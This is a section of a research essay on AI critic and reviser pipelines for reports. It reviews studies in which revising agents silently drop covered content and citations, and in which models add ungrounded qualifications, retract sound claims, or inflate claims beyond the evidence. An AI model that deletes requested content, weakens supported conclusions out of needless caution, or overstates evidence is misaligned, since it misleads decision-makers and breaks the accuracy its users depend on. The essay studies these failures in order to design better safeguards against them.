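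EFEC achieved the highest attribution partly by deleting content. One passage named the judge who led an Indian pay commission, said the commission began in 2014, and gave the wrong year for its report. RARR changed the year from 2016 to 2015. EFEC reduced the passage to one true sentence about 2014, dropping the judge and the report.

Even after RARR's edits, more than half of the sentences lacked full support. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the passages by hand until every sentence had support, and preserved 88% of the text. The harmonic mean of attribution and preservation was 93.6%. So attribution could be improved much further without rewriting everything.

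Some of RARR's failures would matter in a strategic report. In one case, a model had reasoned that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found a page saying that he has four fingers and corrected the number, but left the conclusion that depended on it unchanged. On a set of questions that require such reasoning, all three editors lowered the accuracy of the final answers, by up to 2.6%.

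RARR also tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, and the score can discourage good research. For the claim that California produces more peaches than Georgia, a search for the sentence itself found a supporting article. A neutral question about which state produces the most peaches found a newer article naming South Carolina. The second result received a lower score because it required a larger edit.

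In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) lists RARR's main limitation as the possibility that a supported edit changes the original intent. Huang also argues that a local revision preserves more of the useful work when an otherwise correct answer contains only one unsupported modifier. Claim (b) fits this description well, because the reviser needs to change only what the 60% refers to.

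### What deep research agents break when they revise

Gao and colleagues warned that RARR wasn't ready for long documents. Chen and colleagues tested revision on full research reports in January 2026. They used 266 research questions, each with a list of points that experts thought a good report should cover, and five agents: OpenAI's agent running on o4-mini, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research, Tongyi DeepResearch and DR Tulu. Each agent wrote a report and then revised it after one of three kinds of feedback:

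- **Content feedback** asked for something the draft lacked. A model received a point that the draft had failed to cover fully, with the reason for its score, and turned it into a natural request.
- **Format feedback** asked for a change in presentation, such as a glossary, clearer headings or a short summary. It should have left the content intact.
- **Self-reflection** told the agent only to reflect on its report and revise it.

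A judge model gave each point a score $s_i$ of 0 if the report didn't cover it, 0.5 for partial coverage and 1 for full coverage. The incorporation rate after content feedback is the share of requested points that reach a score of 1. For format feedback, the judge decides whether the agent followed the request. The break rate is the share of points already covered, at least in part, whose score falls:

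$$\text{Break rate} = \frac{|\{i : s_i^{\text{old}} > 0 \text{ and } s_i^{\text{new}} < s_i^{\text{old}}\}|}{|\{i : s_i^{\text{old}} > 0\}|}.$$

Suppose the ministry's experts list 15 points of equal weight, and the draft fully covers ten of them. The official asks for an eleventh. The agent adds it, but now covers two of the original ten only partially and drops another. The incorporation rate is 100% and the break rate is 3/10, or 30%. If partial coverage counts as half, total coverage has fallen from 10/15 to 9/15, although the official sees that the agent did what they asked.

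The real results were similar:

| Agent | Content requests met | Break rate, content feedback | Break rate, format feedback | Break rate, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

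The agents met over 90% of content requests, but their break rates averaged 31% under content feedback and 21% under format feedback. The range of 16% to 28% given earlier makes revision on request look safer than it was, because it averages each agent's results over all three kinds of feedback. Under content feedback, total coverage fell for every agent except DR Tulu, by 0.9 to 11.5 percentage points depending on the agent and the set of questions. Coverage fell less than the break rates might suggest because a break can be a drop from full to partial coverage, and a revision can also add points nobody requested.

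One agent was asked to vary the length of the sentences in an article about the software company Palantir. It did so, but without being asked, it also dropped the closing paragraph, which described the company's plans to expand beyond government work.

Some apparent breaks could be judging errors. Two of the researchers checked 30 points that the judge had marked as broken and agreed with 95.8% of its scores before and after revision. This is good evidence that most of the recorded breaks were real, although the check couldn't find breaks that the judge had missed.

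After three revisions, agents were still breaking roughly 20% to 30% of what they had covered, and they also undid earlier repairs. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of requests after its first revision, but by the last one only 66% of all the requests so far were still satisfied. Agents broke less when one message contained several requests, so a pipeline should probably give the reviser all of the critic's findings at once instead of starting a new rewrite for each.

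Citations also got worse. On average, first drafts from OpenAI's agent had 29.3 cited claims, and the sources supported 20.6 of them. After content feedback, the drafts averaged 23.0 cited claims, with 11.4 supported. About half of the drop in supported claims came from citing fewer claims. The rest came from a fall in the share of cited claims that the sources supported, from about 70% to about 50%. After self-reflection, 68% of the reports from Perplexity's agent contained no citations.

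These experiments simulate requests from a user who wants more content or a different format. A critic usually identifies a specific sentence and quotes a passage from the source, which may allow a smaller edit. The break rates are therefore a reason to be cautious about letting an agent rewrite its report, but only a rough guide to how much damage a reviser would do with precise findings.

### Giving the revision to a separate model

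Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies on 75 of the questions. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, with instructions to make no other changes, and the original agent carried it out. In the second, a separate model made the revisions: Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a fairly small open model that follows instructions well. It could run up to ten Google searches per revision, each returning five pages.

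For OpenAI's agent under content feedback, the results were:

| | Agent revises as usual | Agent follows an edit plan | Separate reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break rate | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| Change in coverage, in points | −3.7 | +2.2 | +5.1 |
| Change in citation faithfulness, in points | −22.2 | −26.3 | −30.4 |
| Change in claim groundedness, in points | −13.9 | −13.8 | −9.4 |

The separate reviser cut the break rate by almost two thirds and turned a loss of coverage into a gain, but citation faithfulness fell from 74.6% to 44.2%. Someone who compared only the content of the two versions would have preferred the one with less reliable citations.

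With the separate reviser, groundedness fell less than it did when the agent revised as usual, despite the drop in faithfulness. This is apparently because the reviser attached citations to many more claims, though most of its citations failed. The share of claims with citations, which is groundedness divided by faithfulness, was about 51% in the first drafts, 45% after the usual revision and 64% after the separate reviser's. These shares are approximate because they come from averages over many reports.

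DR Tulu's results were partly similar. The separate reviser lowered its break rate from 25.6% to 9.5%, but the loss of faithfulness grew from 4.1 to 8.4 points and the loss of groundedness from 4.0 to 11.3. The edit plan worked better for DR Tulu, reducing the break rate to 14.1% and slightly improving both citation scores. Neither remedy helped much with format requests, where the reviser lowered the break rate only from 19.1% to 16.8% for OpenAI's agent and from 13.1% to 12.6% for DR Tulu.

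Chen and colleagues don't claim to know why citations get worse. One possibility is that the reviser hadn't done the original research and cited pages after a quick search. A small model may also be worse at citing. The test can't separate these explanations, because the reviser differed from OpenAI's agent in both respects. A useful follow-up would compare two copies of the same model as revisers, giving only one of them the full text of every cited source.

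Chen and colleagues also ran a stronger OpenAI agent, o3-deep-research, on ten questions. It broke 19.1% of covered points under content feedback and 8.4% under format feedback, and its coverage under content feedback still fell by 11.3 points. Both breakage rates are lower than the smaller agent's, but ten questions are too few for a firm comparison. Like the other agents, o3-deep-research dates from 2025, so this run is weak evidence about current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may break fewer points.

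### Confining edits to flagged claims

Both remedies had a model write out the whole report again, and it could drop a citation or a qualifying phrase from any sentence it reproduced. In a safer design, the reviser returns new wording only for the flagged sentences. Ordinary software then inserts that wording into the old text and leaves every other sentence unchanged.

*Deep Academic Survey* (2026) describes a system for writing literature reviews in which a reviewer model chooses the smallest sufficient repair: no change, a direct edit, a new plan for one paragraph, or a new plan for the section. This can limit the damage from a revision, but the reviewer doesn't read the source papers, so it can't tell whether a citation supports its claim.

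FactCorrector, a method from IBM, uses evidence to decide which claims to flag (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026, *FACTCORRECTOR*). It splits a text into small claims, retrieves passages for each, and estimates which passages support or contradict which claims. It then uses these relations to calculate the probability that each claim is true. Each probability starts at 0.5, and the claim counts as true if the evidence raises it above 0.5, false if the evidence lowers it below 0.5, and unverified if it stays at 0.5. The reviser receives the false and unverified claims, together with all the passages connected to the false ones.

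FactCorrector corrects false claims but removes unverified ones, including any claim whose score stays at exactly 0.5 because the search found no relevant passage. It would delete a true claim whose only source is behind a paywall. This approach suits short factual answers better than advice. In the transformer report, for example, it might delete "the ministry should order a two-year reserve" because no web page supports it.

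If the reviser may edit only the flagged claim, it can't fix the summary that repeats the claim or the recommendation that depends on it. The pipeline therefore needs to track which other sentences use each claim.

### Linking each claim to its source

A table that the writer fills in while reading can provide this information. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which presents a group of AI agents that write and check scientific papers, argues that such a record is cheap to make at that point and hard to reconstruct later from finished prose. For the transformer report, the table might look like this after the repairs:

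| Claim | Evidence | Verdict on the draft | Repair | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Source 1: 50 weeks in 2021, 120 in 2025 | Partial | Corrected | (c), summary, budget section |
| (b) | Source 2: 60% of the largest units | Insufficient | Narrowed | (c) |
| (c) | None for failure rates or outage costs | Evidence gap | Open | The official's decision |

AutoPaper, a writing system described in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), records similar details for every sentence: its source, the state of its citation, whether the evidence supports it, how firmly it makes its point, and what the reviser should do next. The "Used by" column would have helped with the error about Homer Simpson's fingers, because the reviser could have followed it from the corrected number to the conclusion.

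The table should also keep old versions. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing the claim, its evidence and the result of the check separately. If a later check contradicts a claim, the original stays in the log and the system adds a corrected version. A reviser in a third round could then see that "tripled" had already been replaced, and why. A log alone may not be enough, because the agents that undid their own repairs in the tests by Chen and colleagues had the earlier feedback in their context. But software could compare each new draft with the log.

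The best numbers on such records come from XCIENTIST, an automated research system that links claims to source passages, code and experiments. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, compared it with three other research systems on three tasks. They checked whether sources supported the ideas, whether the code matched the method, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. They called a claim "drifted" if it no longer matched its evidence and "unverifiable" if the records were too incomplete to tell. Adding up their counts gives:

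| | Checks | Drifted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) |
| Three other systems | 344 | 14 (4.1%) | 172 (50.0%) |

Most of the advantage is in the last column. Better records allowed an auditor to reach a verdict in far more cases, but this doesn't show that XCIENTIST's claims were more often true. Wang and colleagues also built the system they were evaluating, and each system made its own claims, some of which may have been easier to document. The result is still encouraging for critic models, because a claim that nobody can trace is hard to repair.

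A table's reliability depends on how thoroughly the sources were read. *ScientistCrew*'s citation auditor reads only abstracts, so it has to mark a claim as unverifiable if the support is in the body of the paper.

### Rechecking after every edit

A reviser can introduce a new error when correcting a sentence, so the critic should check the corrected sentence against the source again, along with any claims that depend on it. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this in rounds. Software first checks the paper's structure and the links from claims to sources. An independent agent then looks for numbers, comparisons and conclusions that go beyond the data. This agent works on a read-only copy so that it can't edit the paper, and the writer receives a list of failures to fix before the next round.

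The pipeline also needs a rule for accepting revisions. FactCorrector keeps a new version only if its factual precision, the share of its claims that have support, is higher than before. Otherwise it restores the old version and stops. Restoring the old version is useful, but a harmful edit can still pass this test. In the ministry's report, five of the ten claims have support. If a reviser deletes three unsupported claims and one supported claim, precision rises from 50% (5 of 10) to 67% (4 of 6), so the revision is accepted even though it removes a sound claim.

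A stricter rule would check each claim and accept an edit only if the flagged claim is now supported or marked as unsupported, and if every claim that was supported before still is. The critic can also make mistakes when rechecking, so a person should review any edit that removes a supported claim or changes a recommendation.

Repeated rewriting may achieve little when evidence is missing, because rewording cannot supply it. *GANDR* (2026) tested an audit-and-rewrite loop for legal answers, in which the writer could cite only rules that the system had already retrieved. No answer that failed the audit passed after rewriting. In 13 runs, the loop reached its limit and returned the answer with a failure notice and a record of the audit. Without the loop, the system would have issued the same 13 answers with no warning, so the loop's only benefit was to flag them. This is one small result from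 one system.

*Deep Academic Survey* instead keeps the latest version of a section after at most three rounds, even if the reviewer still has objections. For a ministry, *GANDR*'s approach is better. If the reviser can't find what an outage costs, another round of editing won't help, and the official should receive claim (c) with its open question attached.

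## Correcting a conclusion and weakening it

A reviser can keep every claim in a report and still change its advice by stating the claims more or less strongly. "Delivery times may have lengthened" and "delivery times rose from 50 to 120 weeks" are about the same fact, but only the second gives an official much reason to buy spare transformers. The evidence sometimes does require a weaker claim, and a critic has to distinguish those cases from ones where it is only adding caution.

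### The parts of claim strength

A revision can change one part of a claim's strength without changing the others. An example is this forecast from the transformer report: "Delivery times for large power transformers will exceed 100 weeks in 2028."

| Part | What it concerns | A weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | How fully the writer commits to the claim | "Some evidence suggests that delivery times will exceed 100 weeks" |
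| Scope | Which cases, places and times the claim covers | "Delivery times for the largest units will exceed 100 weeks" |
| Probability | How likely the event is | "There is a 60% chance that delivery times will exceed 100 weeks" |
| Confidence in the evidence | How good the basis for the claim is | "This forecast rests on a single survey" |

Weakening one part can justify strengthening another. If waits exceed 100 weeks for every class of large transformer, they also exceed 100 weeks for the largest class, so

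$$P(\text{every class}) \le P(\text{largest class}).$$

A forecaster might reasonably give a 60% chance that a forecast holds for every class of unit and an 85% chance that it holds for the largest units. A reviser who narrows the forecast to the largest units and also adds "may" has probably corrected for the same weakness twice.

### Likelihood and confidence in ICD 203

American intelligence analysts have to keep probability and confidence apart. The rule is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), or ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for the agencies it oversees. Analysts must express likelihood in terms from a fixed scale:

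| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence concerns the basis for the judgment, such as the quality and quantity of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. An analyst may state both, but not in the same sentence.

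Probability and confidence are different because two forecasts can have the same probability but very different evidence behind them. Suppose two forecasters both give a 70% chance that waits will still exceed 100 weeks in 2028. One has studied 10 earlier shortages, 7 of which lasted that long, and the other has studied 100, 70 of which did. Both then learn of five more shortages, all of which ended early. The first forecaster's estimate falls to 7 in 15, or 47%, while the second's falls only to 70 in 105, or 67%. The official needs the probability to calculate whether a spare pays for itself. Confidence helps the official decide whether to pay for more research before ordering.

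A National Intelligence University paper, written around 2019 and made public in 2024, traces the separate-sentence rule to readers' confusion. Analysts had used confidence levels without defining them, including in the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 a deputy director told analysts working on the most prominent products to state likelihood and confidence separately. ODNI made this a general rule two years later.

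The confusion continued, partly because the two measures aren't fully independent. In the paper's fictional example, analysts can reasonably say that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have moderate confidence in this, but not that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that they have low confidence. Poor evidence can't justify near certainty. A critic can avoid some of this trouble by naming the weakness instead of grading it, since the official learns more from "Source 1 ends in 2025" than from "moderate confidence".

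ICD 203 also tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". That applies well to the forecasts and inferences in a strategic report, but less well to claim (c), the recommendation, because American intelligence agencies don't recommend policy.

### The same doubt in two places

A correction is warranted when a claim goes beyond the evidence and the change removes the excess. An ungrounded qualification is a doubt or limit without a basis in the material the model was given. The same phrase can be a warranted correction in one claim and an ungrounded qualification in another. "For the largest units" belongs in claim (b), because source 2 gives the 60% only for those units. It would be wrong in claim (a), because source 1 covers large power transformers in general. A critic that has both sources can quickly tell whether the phrase belongs.

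A harder pair involves the reasonable thought that waits may not stay where they were in 2025. Suppose a reviser adds it to two sentences:

> Delivery times rose from 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2025, although they may since have fallen.

> A unit that fails in 2028 will take 120 weeks to replace, if delivery times stay at their 2025 level.

Both additions respond to the same gap, since source 1 ends in 2025. The condition in the sentence about 2028 is a warranted correction, because without it the sentence would extend a 2025 figure by three years. The doubt in the sentence about 2021 to 2025 is ungrounded, because the original claim stayed within the years that source 1 covers and source 1 contains no sign of a later fall. That doubt gives the official a reason to distrust a sound figure. To tell these cases apart, a critic has to check whether the original sentence went beyond its evidence,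 not just whether the doubt is sensible.

### How GPT models weaken authors' claims

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, by Liao and colleagues, measured how often models do this to scientific papers. The study used 77 paragraphs from 20 peer-reviewed computer science papers published before ChatGPT. The paragraphs compared the work with earlier research, stated its contributions, analysed results or discussed their meaning. Twelve models each received only a paragraph, one sentence about its place in the paper, and a request to revise the paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review".

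A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared each rewrite with the original in two ways. It first labelled every sentence. Three kinds counted as ungrounded qualifications:

- a statement that the results do not show something, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish" a broader conclusion
- a doubt or missing check that the original paragraph doesn't mention
- a vague limit, such as "in the evaluated settings", that doesn't name the settings

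The rate is the number of such sentences per 100 words:

$$R_U = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{ungrounded qualifications}}{\text{words}}.$$

The model also listed the 482 claims in the originals and recorded what happened to each. A claim counts as softened if the rewrite makes it more tentative or confines it to the tested settings. It counts as retracted if the rewrite openly rejects the original claim or calls it unproven.

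| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | 15% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
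| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6-astra stands out on every measure. The originals averaged 128 words, so its rate is roughly one ungrounded qualification per paragraph. It retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results. One of these paragraphs originally said that the method did well on certain datasets because they were simpler. GPT-6-astra replaced this explanation with a statement that the comparisons didn't separate text length from other differences between the datasets.

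The count of qualifications seems fairly reliable. When the researchers inserted sentences of known type into the originals, the coder flagged 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and only 6% of the ordinary claims and genuine limitations. Retractions are harder to identify. Two other models that tracked the claims disagreed with the first about many retractions, but both also found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's rewrites.

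A lack of information doesn't fully explain the behaviour. In a second task, the models wrote new paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results, including the unfavourable ones. GPT-6-astra still added 0.98 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words to discussion sections, compared with 0.22 for the next highest model.

### What the request changes

The wording of the request had a large effect. Liao and colleagues gave some of the models the same paragraphs with nine different instructions:

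| Request | GPT-6-astra: softened | GPT-6-astra: retracted | Claude Opus 5.5: softened | Claude Opus 5.5: retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish it | 9% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for an internal report | 7% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a leading conference | 11% | 0.0% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% | 15% | 1.1% |
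| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under harsh reviewers | 33% | 5.8% | 14% | 0.6% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% | not given | not given |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% | not given | not given |

No model added ungrounded qualifications when polishing, even for a leading conference. So neither editing itself nor the mention of a conference causes the weakening. Asking the model to aim for acceptance had a smaller effect than asking it to answer criticism, although both requests concern the same review.

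The last two requests, which don't mention reviewers, matter most for a critic because they resemble what a developer would naturally write. When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6-astra added 0.61 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, about 80% of the 0.77 it added for peer review in a run at the same time. Asking for claims as strong as the evidence warrants lowered this to 0.39, but the model still softened 31% of the claims. The same request roughly halved Claude's rate, from 0.11 to 0.05, but GPT-5.5 did no better with it (0.24) than with the peer review request (0.20).

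This is less surprising given that the models were asked to fit each claim to the evidence without having the parts of the paper that contained it. The result shows how these models behave when they can't check a claim, so the same instruction might still work if they had the full paper.

Repeated review made things worse. In another test, a model wrote a critical review of the paragraph, revised the paragraph to answer its own review, and repeated this twice. It had no new evidence at any stage. The share of the original claims that stood retracted after each round was:

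| Writer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-6-astra | 25.3% | 21.4% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.6% |

Revision changed one paper's claim that its network "has better stability properties" to "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". Models that only polished the text retracted less than 1% of the claims over three rounds. GPT-6-astra's retraction figures may have fallen only because retracted claims disappeared from the text and were no longer counted. By the third round, the four models had dropped between 24% and 30% of the claims, and the paragraphs had grown to two or three times their original length.

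A pipeline has the same structure if a critic without the sources sends objections to a reviser that accepts them all. Telling the reviser to "address the comments" gives it no way to reject a baseless objection.

### Checking the changes against the full papers

These counts can't show whether the weakening was a mistake, because the original claims may have been too strong. Two PhD students therefore read the full papers without knowing which model had written the rewrites or what it had been asked. They judged 58 claims from GPT-6-astra's answers to a reviewer's likely concerns, 46 of which the tracking model had marked as retracted.

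Most of the changes were good ones. Both students found that 48 of the claims had changed, and they agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary. The verdict depended heavily on what the paper supported:

| What both students concluded about the claim | Changes | Both called the change warranted | Both called it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's results support less than it states, or contradict it | 20 | 20 | 0 |
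| It explains a result, and the results neither confirm nor refute it | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| The paper's results support it as stated | 4 | 0 | 4 |

So GPT-6-astra often chose the right claims to back away from, even though it had seen only one paragraph. It was right to retract the explanation about simpler datasets, for example, but it didn't need to weaken a claim about summaries in the journal eLife. It wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", but readability scores elsewhere in the paper showed that the eLife summaries simplified their papers more than other summaries did.

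The sample consists mostly of apparent retractions, although GPT-6-astra softened several times as many claims as it retracted. Only 12 claims came from outside the apparent retractions, too few to show much about whether the softening was justified. The students also used the word "retraction" more sparingly, agreeing on it in only 18 of the 58 cases.

The added qualifications did worse. The students examined 60 of them, from GPT-6-astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification is true but gives a careful reader no new information, often because the original had already limited the claim.

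Liao and colleagues also tried to automate the check by having a language model judge the claims from the sheets of methods and results instead of the full papers. Two other students, given the same sheets, agreed with its verdict on 9 of 12 claims that it labelled as supported and on none of the 12 that it labelled as overstated or contradicted. A critic's verdict that a claim is too strong may therefore be much less reliable than its verdict that a claim is fine, at least when it works from a summary.

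### AI reviewers and human readers disagree

AI reviewers preferred the more cautious texts. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used a scale from 1 to 10 to score rewrites that answered a reviewer's likely concerns and rewrites that had only been polished. GPT-6-astra's cautious versions scored 1.22 points higher overall and 1.84 points higher for soundness than the polished ones. Some of that difference could be deserved, since soundness was judged by whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph.

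To test what the qualifications contributed, another model deleted only those parts from 144 of the cautious rewrites. The overall score fell by 0.82 points and soundness by 1.12. Some of the drop may have come from other effects of shortening the text, since it was larger where the deletion removed more words. But the drop was still 0.41 points where the deletion removed less than 15% of the words.

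Four senior PhD students read GPT-6-astra's polished and cautious versions of 20 paragraphs, never both versions of the same one:

| Rating | Polished | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1 to 7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort to understand (1 to 7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The AI reviewers had given the cautious versions higher marks for clarity, but the four human readers found them harder to follow. The human readers still answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. Four readers are too few to generalize from, but a pipeline that accepts a revision whenever an AI judge scores it higher could accumulate qualifications that its human readers don't want.

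### When revision makes claims too strong

Other requests push models to strengthen claims. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) gave two models short scientific paragraphs whose cautious wording matched the accompanying data, and asked them to make each paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program counted a revision as drifting if it added a number that wasn't in the data, added a promotional or comparative term such as "dramatically", or removed a word of caution.

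All 45 revisions drifted. With rules that told the models to stay within the evidence, 28 of 45 still did:

| Model | Rules | Revisions that drifted | Promotional or comparative terms added | Words of caution removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 30 of 30 | 54 | 96 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | 19 of 30 | 0 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 15 of 15 | 2 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 9 of 15 | 0 | 11 |

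The 45 revisions come from three paragraphs that the researchers invented, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The word "compelling" encourages exaggeration. The program also couldn't distinguish a necessary "may" from an unnecessary one, so some of the drift could have been good editing. The rules stopped the promotional language completely but were less effective at preserving caution.

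*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a larger experiment that didn't ask for compelling prose. Five models paraphrased or simplified sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and rewrote the findings as news. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the outputs were more or less certain than the original. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The exact rates are uncertain because people agreed only weakly about such shifts, but the study's automatic judge matched the human consensus better than a typical annotator did.

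Counts of cautious words in real documents fit this pattern, but they can't show whether the caution was justified. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that cautious words became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while the frequency of assertive words hardly changed. Clinicians who edited AI-drafted medical notes added 10,381 cautious expressions to the passages they replaced and removed 6,990, according to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026).

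Both kinds of drift can affect the same report. A model tends to weaken firm claims when asked to check them and to strengthen cautious ones when asked to rewrite them, in both cases without new information about the subject. For example, a critic could add doubts to the forecast in a ministry's report, and a later editing pass could remove the necessary condition from the sentence about 2028.

### The case for telling a critic not to weaken conclusions

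A developer might respond to these experiments by instructing the critic to leave the strength of conclusions alone. The argument for such a rule has five premises:

1. Drafts contain conclusions that the evidence supports as stated.
2. A model that checks a text tends to weaken claims even without evidence against them.
3. Weakening a sound conclusion harms the decision.
4. The pipeline's other checks don't catch the harm.
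5. An explicit rule would reduce it.

The first premise is clearly true of some conclusions, such as the conclusion that waiting times for transformers more than doubled. The rewriting experiments support the second premise for recent GPT models. The support is weaker for Claude, which softened 15% of claims when the request mentioned peer review.

A calculation illustrates the third. Suppose that a spare costs €5 million, a missing transformer costs €80,000 a week, and the spare saves 120 weeks of waiting. The spare pays for itself if the probability of needing it is above

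$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{80{,}000\times 120} \approx 52\%.$$

If the report calls this need "likely" on the ICD 203 scale, the probability is at least 55%, which is above the 52% threshold at which the official should buy. If a reviser changes "likely" to "possible", the official can no longer tell whether the probability is above that threshold.

The fourth premise holds logically for citation checks. Any source that supports "rose from 50 to 120 weeks" also supports "may have lengthened", so weakening a claim can only help it pass. AI reviewers' scores suggest that judging general quality won't catch the problem either.

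The fifth premise has the least evidence. In the closest test, Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the original's meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed it. Such an instruction can correct a general bias without preserving the certainty of the individual sentence that an official relies on.

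### Why the rule could turn a critic into an advocate

The argument also doesn't apply to conclusions that the evidence does not support. If the critic may not weaken those, it has to defend whatever the writer first concluded. In the rewriting experiment, a rule against weakening would have blocked all 20 changes that the students considered warranted because a claim was overstated or contradicted. ICD 203 forbids analysts from shaping their assessments for advocacy, and a critic that defends a draft's recommendation regardless of the evidence comes close to doing that.

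Such conclusions are common in the reports that a critic would review. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) extracted the main conclusions from research reports by seven AI systems. One agent searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the combined evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5, where 3 or more means a material difference.

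Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol reached that score. The share was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures are probably somewhat high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. But even if a third of those scores are wrong, a critic will often find conclusions it should weaken.

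Claude Opus 5.5 weakened fewer of the authors' claims than GPT-5.6-sol did, but it overstated the evidence in its own reports about twice as often. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to choose a critic just because it leaves claims unchanged.

A ban on weakening conclusions still allows the reviser to strengthen them, so over several rounds the report's conclusions can only become firmer.

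### Changing strength only on named evidence

A better rule treats both directions alike: the critic may make a claim stronger or weaker only if it names a piece of evidence that requires the change. The evidence can be a passage in a source or a demonstrated error in the reasoning. ODNI similarly tells analysts to explain how new information or different reasoning led them to change a major judgment. For the transformer report, the rule works like this:

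| Proposed change | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Tripled" to "rose from 50 to 120 weeks" | The two figures in source 1 | Accept |
| "May have lengthened" to "rose from 50 to 120 weeks" | The same two figures | Accept, although the claim becomes stronger |
| "Rose" to "reportedly rose" | None | Reject |
| "Should order a reserve" to "may wish to consider its options" | None | Reject, and report the missing premises |
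| "Should order a reserve" to "should not order a reserve" | Records showing that outages cost less than the spares | Accept |

The last row addresses the charge of advocacy. Under the rule, the critic can overturn the whole recommendation, but only if it gives a reason that the official can inspect.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* describes a research system with similar constraints. Its agents must ground their objections in literature, data, methods or experimental records, and every new version of a hypothesis includes a note on what evidence changed and why. This is a precedent for the design, but the paper does not measure whether such notes keep claims at the right strength.

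The best evidence for the rule comes from a further experiment by Singha Roy and colleagues. They had two models write reports with or without the full text of the documents they cited, and with or without instructions to fit their claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions that materially overstated the evidence was:

| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
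| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
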